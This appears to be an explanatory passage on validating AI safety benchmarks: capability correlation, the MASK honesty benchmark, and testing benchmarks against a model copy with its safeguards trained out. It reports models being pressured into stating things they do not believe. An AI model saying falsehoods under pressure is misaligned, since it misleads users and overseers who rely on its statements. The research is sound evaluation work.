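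A strong correlation with capability limits what the spread in safety scores can show, though the benchmark may still be valid, since capable models could really be safer in some respects. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variance in the safety scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, adjusting for capability reduces it to about 4.4 points, and some of that is noise. A DI calculated from the original scores doesn't measure how much of the spread is related to capability.

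*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tries to separate honesty from knowledge. It first asks neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. A model that states a mistaken belief therefore doesn't count as dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

Developers can also check a safety benchmark by comparing two models that are similarly capable but differ in safety. To create such a pair, they can train the safeguards out of a copy of a model and confirm that its scores on general benchmarks are unchanged. If the original and the copy get similar scores on the safety benchmark, the benchmark does not detect a known difference in safety, even if it separates other models well.
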